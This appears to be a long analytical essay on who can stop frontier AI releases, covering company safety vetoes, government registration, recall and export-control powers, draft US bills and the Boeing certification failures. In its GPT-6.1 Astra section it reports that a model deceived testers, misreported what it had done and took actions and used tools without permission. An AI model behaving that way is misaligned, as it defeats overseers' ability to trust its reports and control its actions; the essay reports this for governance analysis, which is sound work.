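In July 2026 Heidecke left OpenAI and Saachi Jain took over, at first temporarily. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report on the change, describes a new structure in which the safety department answers to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this structure would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Reviewers who join at the design stage can prevent problems instead of only refusing approval later. But the head of safety now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research progress.

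A dispute followed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that it had done so at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the Financial Times report, then added the denial and conceded that her outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. A spokesperson told her the team still existed and that its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

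Both sides agree that different senior people now lead the work on different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form one team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team any longer held "the whole picture", while OpenAI implies in its reply that Jain does. This matters for release decisions because a model that is tolerable on each danger separately may still worry someone who looks at all of them together, and the Safety Advisory Group depends on staff to tell it so. The group is a separate body, and neither side claims that OpenAI abolished it.

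### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to take on more complex tasks without human help, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it announced that it would hold the model back, after its own researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the fullest list of these concerns. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

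Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and "avoiding laziness", which means not giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, so the people who judged it had to weigh that improvement against the related problem of keeping it within its authorisation.

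This is the clearest public case in which OpenAI's safety staff objected to a model and the company did not release it. The objections also concern deception and reliability, the kind of problem that OpenAI promised to treat as a reason to block a launch after the sycophancy episode. This is consistent with the rule change having worked, but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed the connection. Another possible explanation is the framework, which requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with High capability in a tracked category.

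None of the reports names the person who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but under version 2 the head of safety can only recommend, so the formal decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. Whoever made it may have accepted the advice readily, or the directors may have pressed for it. The timing also makes the case a poor test of what happens when only the safety staff are urging caution. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, its agents' behaviour was in the news, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Overriding the researchers that week would have been hard to justify.

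Reports also differ on how long the decision was meant to last. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay. OpenAI published a safety document for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, so the refusal stopped one model but not the rest of the product line.

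### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start from November to January to meet higher standards of security and alignment. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and building restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

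Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. On that account, nobody objected or was overruled. He announced that the company would wait for better safeguards, which a chief executive can do under any of the procedures in the table. Reports do not establish whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

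The scope of the decision is also uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a report from CNN's wire service, opens by reporting that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It also notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months. Mathur describes only the delay to training, as does the passage from Amodei that Common Dreams quotes. The training delay is well supported, but only one report describes a release pause.

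Six weeks is a substantial wait in an industry where, as Amodei pointed out, only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Anthropic had also listed its shares on 19 November, and its value had already fallen from 2 trillion dollars on the first day to about 1.3 trillion. The announcement shows that a chief executive can voluntarily accept a commercial cost for safety, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if his safety staff wanted a six-month delay.

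Some critics doubt that such choices are a sound basis for trust. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic should be judged by its actions, meaning its lobbying, which he believed had supported weak federal rules. The delay is also an action, so it counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and can end it without anyone else's agreement.

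### Whether safety staff should hold a binding veto

The strongest reason for a binding veto is that the people who now make the decision have much to gain from a release. OpenAI was trying to launch GPT-4o before a rival's conference. GPT-6.1 Astra was on an October release schedule, and Anthropic now has shareholders who can see its value fall within hours. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

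When the evidence is mixed, as it was before the sycophantic update, even a careful executive who expects to benefit from a launch will tend to find the favourable evidence more convincing. An adviser can point this out, but the same executive then decides whether the adviser is right. A veto would let someone with less to gain from the launch block it in doubtful cases.

If the consent of OpenAI's advisers were necessary, the product team would also have to persuade them. At present the advisers must persuade the chief executive to stop, and the text even calls for their recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A product manager who knew months ahead that the advisers had to consent would schedule more than a week for testing.

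Opponents of a veto argue first that it would blur accountability. OpenAI's rules make one person responsible for the whole decision, including the remaining risk. If a safety officer must also agree, the chief executive can blame the officer for a costly delay and, after an accident, point out that the officer approved the deployment. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a related worry about government approval, writing that companies might carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A safety officer's approval could give companies the same cover, especially since nobody can yet measure a model's dangers reliably.

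Shared approval can blur accountability, but so can an advisory role, because a chief executive can say that the advisory group raised no objection. A record of who agreed to what, and on which evidence, protects accountability, and a company can keep one under either arrangement. Under Anthropic's 2025 joint decision process, two people answered for each release, which is few enough to hold both responsible.

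A more serious objection is that reviewers who answer only for accidents are too cautious, and Jain's remark about laziness shows how that could affect a product. A model that stops to ask permission at every step would rarely exceed its authority, but it would be close to useless for long tasks. Someone has to weigh the risk of a model overstepping against the loss of usefulness. A safety officer with a veto but no responsibility for whether the model works would consider only the risk, and users would be left with a less useful model.

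A veto also puts pressure on the person who holds it. An adviser can put an early doubt in writing without stopping a launch, but the same doubt from a veto-holder might cost the company billions, and colleagues would know whom to blame. Some people would stop raising doubts they could not prove. Management could also get around the veto by choosing an agreeable officer, splitting up the team that supplies the evidence, or allowing too little time for tests. These risks are a good reason to protect the veto-holder but a weaker reason to limit safety staff to advice, because management can put the same pressure on an adviser, whose only recourse is to resign.

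The four cases give only limited support to either side. Expert testers with a veto would probably have stopped the sycophantic update, if they had been willing to block it based on a feeling. In the 2024 GPT-4o launch, lack of time did more damage than lack of authority. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased without any known veto, and Anthropic's chief executive himself announced the delay there. The sample is also skewed, because the public hears about releases that went wrong and pauses that companies want to announce, but seldom about objections that executives quietly overruled without any harm following.

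A rule that the safety officer can stop a release and only the board can overrule that decision would meet several of these objections. A chief executive who disagreed with the officer would have to take the case to the directors, who would hear both sides and record their reasons. The board could still approve the release if it found the officer too cautious, and the directors responsible for going ahead could be named. This would improve on OpenAI's version 2, where the release can proceed unless the directors act in time.

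The hold's effectiveness would depend on how independent the directors are, since they too answer to investors. The person who imposes it would also need protection. Under version 2, a member of OpenAI's advisory group who objected to a major launch would need the leadership's approval within a year to keep the seat.

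## When a government can stop a release

A chief executive can overrule a company's safety staff, and the board can overrule the chief executive, but none of them can overrule a government with the legal power to stop a release. Governments differ in whether they have that power and when they can use it. China requires public AI services to register before launch. The European Union lets developers launch first but can have a model taken off the market afterwards. In the United States, federal testers examine models under agreements that give them no power to block a release, and in 2026 the administration added a voluntary review backed by export law.

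### Registration, recall and testing

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service is open to the mainland public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. Registration is officially a filing rather than a licence, but a provider may not open the service to the public until it has registered, so the administration can block a launch by withholding registration. It had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

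The assessment focuses on what a model tells its users. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, such as requests for material that incites people to overthrow the state. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions, so a model that refuses everything would fail. The rules exempt companies that build or use a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese developer could use a model like Heron internally for months without registering it.

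Under the European Union's AI Act, Heron's developer could launch in Paris without anyone's approval. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary and appropriate. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. These enforcement powers applied from August 2026.

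A power to recall models after release avoids delaying harmless ones, but it leaves the first users of a dangerous model exposed. Recall also comes too late once a model's weights are published, because the Commission could have them removed from official download pages but not from users' computers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has less power than either. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff could test the models and suggest improvements, but neither company promised to wait for its consent before releasing a model.

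Making such tests compulsory would not by itself let the government block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. CAISI could still put pressure on developers by publishing its assessments, but in June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on them.

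### The American events of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It was a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

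The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

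The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though summaries such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describe them as a period before public release. The difference matters to a company that shows new models to large customers months before public release, because the government would have to get access first. Section 3(c) rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". JURIST reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, objected that companies could therefore still release powerful models.

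Anthropic was then preparing two versions of its most capable model: Mythos 5, which it considered too dangerous for the general public, and Fable 5, which was essentially the same model with added safeguards. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal analysis, report that Anthropic gave the government a preview and worked with officials to reduce the risks before release.

On 12 June, days after the public release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model and gave it 90 minutes to comply. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when both parties are in the United States, so the order also covered foreign engineers in California. Anthropic had no way to separate American citizens from everyone else, so it switched off both models worldwide. According to Mondaq,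 the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 19 days.

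Accounts differ on the reason for the directive. In Mondaq, lawyers write that officials cited reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model to create cyber threats, which would make the directive a safety recall. The lawyers also describe a broader policy of securing advanced AI for the government's own use while limiting foreigners' access. The political background suggests retaliation as a third motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February. Neither Mondaq nor CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which reports the ban, claims that the directive was retaliation.

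The directive's wording does not settle why officials issued it. The limit on foreign users suggests a worry about foreigners, since an American can misuse a model just as easily. But export law allowed officials to act only against foreign access, so they might have written the same directive if they had no power to license AI models and wanted Fable 5 offline for another reason.

The next intervention was a request. According to reports cited by Mondaq, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI limited access to this group for two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, puts the group at roughly 100 organisations and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

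In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Latham & Watkins calculated from the order that the voluntary framework was due by 1 August. That week the White House said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

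### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A developer in the United States has no legal duty to show the government a model before releasing it. But officials who dislike a release can use export controls to cut off foreign customers, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this may cut off everyone. Mondaq therefore describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product without a general rule. A developer asked to delay a release has to consider these powers before it refuses. De Mooy says the companies cooperated because they probably expected resistance to harm them more than compliance.

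The administration replies that the framework is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. De Mooy, who criticizes the secrecy, agrees that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless Congress has already granted the power. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also calls the order voluntary in form but considers the classified tests and the review window significant institutions. BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable start.

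Export controls are also narrower than a licensing requirement. The June directive left Anthropic free to serve Americans, and the company cut off all users only because it could not check citizenship. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' nationality. A developer with such data could respond to a second directive by cutting off only foreigners and keeping its American business, which would make the threat of a directive less effective.

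The administration is right on the narrow point of law, and a developer can ignore the framework if the NSA has no interest in its model. The critics' description is more accurate for a frontier company, which sells worldwide and has seen a rival lose its two best models at 90 minutes' notice despite cooperating before the launch. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, so its case did not test whether export law extends this far. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, has since sued over its loss of access.

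The arrangement also lacks protections that a licensing system would normally provide. De Mooy asks officials to publish which kinds of ability bring a model under review, even if the tests stay classified. She points out that export rules have long set public limits on computing hardware and encryption, so a company can work out its obligations in advance. She also wants each review to end in one of a short list of outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. In June 2026 Anthropic could only comply, negotiate or sue.

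### Whether drug-style approval would suit AI

An open approval regime would give officials an explicit power to refuse a release, so they would not have to rely on an implied threat. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell considered applying this model to AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The possibility of refusal gives a company a reason to run tests it might otherwise skip. However, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA system would suit frontier AI poorly.

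The regulator must first be able to observe development. A drug company has to apply to the FDA before it tests a new compound on people, often years before it hopes to sell it. An AI developer trains a model in its own data centres and can start using it the day training ends. Officials might notice the largest training runs because they need huge numbers of chips, but a developer can also make an existing model much more capable with modest further training. Carpenter and Ezell add that the work is spread among several actors. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may build the product people use, so no single company has all the information the regulator needs.

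Approval also relies on experiments to measure the risk. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the medicine and others a placebo, then compare the results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible harms or attach reliable probabilities to them. Testers could measure in a laboratory how often attackers get past Heron's biology filter, but not how many people want to make a pathogen. AI can also harm people who have never used it, such as when a model helps someone release a virus, whereas a bad medicine mainly harms those who take it.

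A regulator also needs a clearly defined product to approve. A tablet has a fixed chemical composition, and the approval covers that tablet for stated uses. Heron has no such fixed form, so updates, filters and new tools would cause a regulator the same trouble they cause a company's own approvers. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem when a company changes how it makes a drug, but a drug doesn't gain new abilities after approval the way an AI model can when someone connects it to the internet.

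Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce a ban. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is evidence that it sometimes can, because one directive took both models out of use worldwide within hours. This worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. An American regulator could do little about a foreign developer's model once users had downloaded it. A ban would also have to cover the developer's internal use, and inspectors would need a way to check that the developer had complied.

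The four premises fail to different degrees. A government could learn more about development by requiring companies to notify it of large training runs, and it can already enforce a ban against a domestic company that hosts its own model. Measuring the risk is much harder, and a sound veto depends on good evidence. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval later, but suggest that governments first learn from lighter regulation and better tests. Their analysis is a strong argument against copying the FDA now, but a weaker one against a narrow power to stop a model when testers have found something specific and severe.

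### Grounds for blocking a release

A narrow power to block a release needs a legal ground, meaning the finding that entitles a government to use it. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both used "unreasonable risk" as that ground. Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill with numerical thresholds. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation.

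| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Who would stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparable harm | The developer, with the attorney general able to sue | Vetoed by the governor |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York, 2025 | Unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The developer, with the attorney general able to sue | Signed after a deal that removed the ban |
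| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Circulated to lawmakers |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outgrow safeguards | The government, under a defined administrative process | Published as an outline |

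Both state bills prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of the listed harms, but neither required an official to approve the release. The developer would have judged the risk first and faced a lawsuit if the state disagreed. This approach avoids a wait for government approval, but a developer may not learn what counts as "unreasonable" until a court rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of its text. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that were too dangerous and left mostly duties to publish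 safety plans and report incidents. Both states now regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but neither state's law bans the release of a model because it is too dangerous.

Amodei discussed blocking releases in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought Trump's order should make testing compulsory. He compared AI models with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), he would let the government block or reverse a deployment for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department shut down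 Anthropic's models without any of the limits he had asked for.

The draft bill that Politico obtained in October is narrower. It drops automated research from the list, so the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

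TechSpot mocks the thresholds because a model expected to kill 49 people and cause $999 million in damage would fall below them, but any numerical limit has this flaw. California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. If an evaluator found that Heron would help a novice produce a dangerous virus, many more than 50 people could die, but a judge might reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent because nobody knew of a novice who was trying. A model that slowly gains influence over its developer's systems would raise the same difficulty, because the danger might become imminent only when it was too late to act. Requiring the risk to be foreseeable and substantial would cover such cases better.

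The strict wording protects developers from weak claims. To suspend Fable 5 under the October bill, officials would have had to persuade a judge that its faulty safeguards threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. The public reports about those safeguards don't come close to showing that, though officials may have had other evidence.

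According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic wrote in its own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The draft arguably does not meet that condition, because it drops one of the framework's four risks.

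Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft. He wants risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or government-licensed outside testers would carry out compulsory tests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the proposal clearly, reports that the government could block commercial release, internal use and even training if it found an unacceptable risk. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that officials could also stop a model whose abilities had passed set limits if its developer had not improved safety and security to match. Amodei also calls for embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor.

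This second ground is easier for officials to establish because it doesn't require them to predict a disaster. They would have to show that Heron had crossed the biology threshold and that its developer lacked the required filter or security, both of which testers can check. The companies' own frameworks already work this way, but here the government would set the limits, so a developer could not relax them when a rival moved ahead.

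The November proposal also gives states more freedom than the October draft. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could set stricter rules. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reads the principles as a minimum. Companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm under ordinary law, which would give them a reason to take precautions that regulators have not thought of.

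Some politicians think any such scheme is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Senators from both parties are drafting a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

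### Favouring incumbents and political misuse

Sacks calls federal approval a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He expects testing delays to hold up models while Chinese developers pull ahead, and he believes established companies want the process because newcomers could not afford it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as predicting "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would come to control the regulator.

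Anthropic's June framework addresses part of this by exempting small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with forty employees would not have to file anything. The queue might also be short, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers. With enough testers, each new model could have its own testing team.

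Large companies can still shape the rules in their own favour despite the exemption. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that companies with many lawyers end up writing the rules aimed at them and use those rules to keep others out. If the five leading developers help to design the compulsory tests, the tests will suit the way those five already work, and the sixth company to cross the threshold will have to adapt. Hot Air alleges that the likely evaluators have financial and family ties to Anthropic. Whether or not that is true, a law could require evaluators to disclose such ties and bar them from judging companies they are connected to. Anthropic's October draft allows developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again would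 still have a reason to please the client.

Political misuse is harder to guard against, because the government that holds the power would be the one abusing it. An administration could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's, citing classified evidence in both cases. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is unfair to Amodei's proposals as a whole, since his June essay asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though a rule that provides those guarantees would be harder to write.

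The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the problem even if officials acted in good faith. The government was in court against the company whose model it suspended, it had published no criteria for the decision, and outsiders could not check its reason. A pretext would be harder to sustain if a judge had to see the evidence first, as in the October draft. However, a hearing takes longer than 90 minutes, and a dangerous model could stay in use until it ended. A law could allow an emergency suspension that lapses after a few days unless a judge extends it.

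The October draft would also limit misuse by giving the power to one department and forbidding all others to use their own. This would stop them from stretching unrelated laws to reach an AI model. But other agencies deal with harms far below 50 deaths or a billion dollars. If a model were helping criminals defraud pensioners, the Federal Trade Commission could not suspend it under this clause, and the Commerce Department would have no grounds to ask a judge to do so.

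## How company safety teams and outside reviewers depend on each other

A judge or official who can stop a release still has to find out whether the model is dangerous, and much of the evidence comes from the developer's own staff. Governments can deal with this dependence in three ways. The regulator can accept the company's own sign-off (reliance). Outsiders can run their own tests and reach their own verdict (independent review). Or the company can decide under government rules that, for example, require a board committee or protect staff who object (regulated self-governance).

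Heron has a filter to stop it from answering questions about dangerous pathogens. A regulator that relied on the developer would accept the finding by the developer's safety advisers that the filter works. An independent reviewer would try to defeat the filter. A regulator overseeing the developer's self-governance might only check that the people who tested the filter did not report to the product team.

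Outside reviewers differ in how much they rely on the company, so a reviewer's approval can mean that someone read the company's test results or that someone spent a month attacking the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. Robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory assessor can catch a badly run test but is less likely to notice a danger the developer didn't test for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them.

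### When the company and the reviewer disagree

Heron's developer and an outside reviewer can each say yes or no, which gives four combinations.

| Developer | Outside reviewer | Result if the reviewer has a veto | Result if the reviewer can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Heron may go out | Heron may go out |
| Yes | No | Heron stays in | Heron may go out over the objection |
| No | Yes | Heron stays in | Heron stays in |
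| No | No | Heron stays in | Heron stays in |

The reviewer's power affects the outcome only when the developer wants to release Heron and the reviewer objects. If the developer refuses, Heron stays unreleased whatever the reviewer thinks, because approval allows a release but does not require one. Similarly, a drug company may shelve a medicine that the regulator has approved. Outside approval therefore does not settle an internal objection. If Heron's safety advisers find a hole in the filter a week after the reviewer's approval, the developer can and should still hold the model back.

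A government can nevertheless penalize a company for refusing its demands. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

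The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use technology, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. That is a fair reason to buy from someone else, but the supply-chain label also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Although the dispute was about terms of use for a model the military already had, a developer that declined to release a model at all could face the same pressure. An approval law could guard against this by barring penalties for refusing to deploy, while leaving agencies free to choose another supplier.

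### What happened when the aviation regulator relied on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. It therefore delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Under an arrangement in place since 2009, some Boeing employees are authorised to check designs against the FAA's rules and approve them on its behalf. The FAA decides which items to delegate and issues the final certificate, but Boeing pays these employees and manages their careers.

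The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee investigated and published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

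The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The second figure may be more worrying for anyone who relies on company staff, because it means a regulator cannot assume that all is well when its delegates make no complaints.

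Boeing also withheld information. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that some authorised representatives knew of the result but the FAA did not. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about changes to MCAS, so airlines' manuals and training materials omitted MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots of fraud.

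The FAA had a veto throughout but used it badly, partly because it did not know how the system behaved. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions, so more government staff would not have solved the whole problem. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

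A government that relied on Heron's safety advisers would need at least these protections and a way for the advisers to report to officials without going through their managers. Even then, the comparison with aviation makes such reliance look safer than it would be. In aviation, an authorised representative checks a design against detailed standards that engineers have refined over decades. Heron's advisers have to judge whether a model is safe while experts still disagree about how to measure that, so a regulator would find it harder to tell an honest mistake from one made to suit the company.

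### Rules for how a company decides

Regulated self-governance is meant to make a company's own refusals to approve a deployment more reliable. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, described one way to organise this in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), adapting a model that banks and other large companies use.

- The first line consists of the research and product teams, which manage the risks of their own work. At Heron's developer, the product team maintains the filter.
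- The second line advises and challenges these teams. It includes risk managers, compliance staff and safety advisers, who might set the standard the filter has to meet.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board, so a manager cannot bury its findings.

An auditor might examine a sample of Heron's test records, discover that staff had skipped half of the required attacks on the filter, and tell the directors, but she would not decide whether to release Heron. A board that hears only from the chief executive could not easily learn about the skipped tests. Schuett acknowledged that there is little good evidence on how well this model of oversight works, and many of the banks that failed in 2008 had risk and audit departments too.

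#### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

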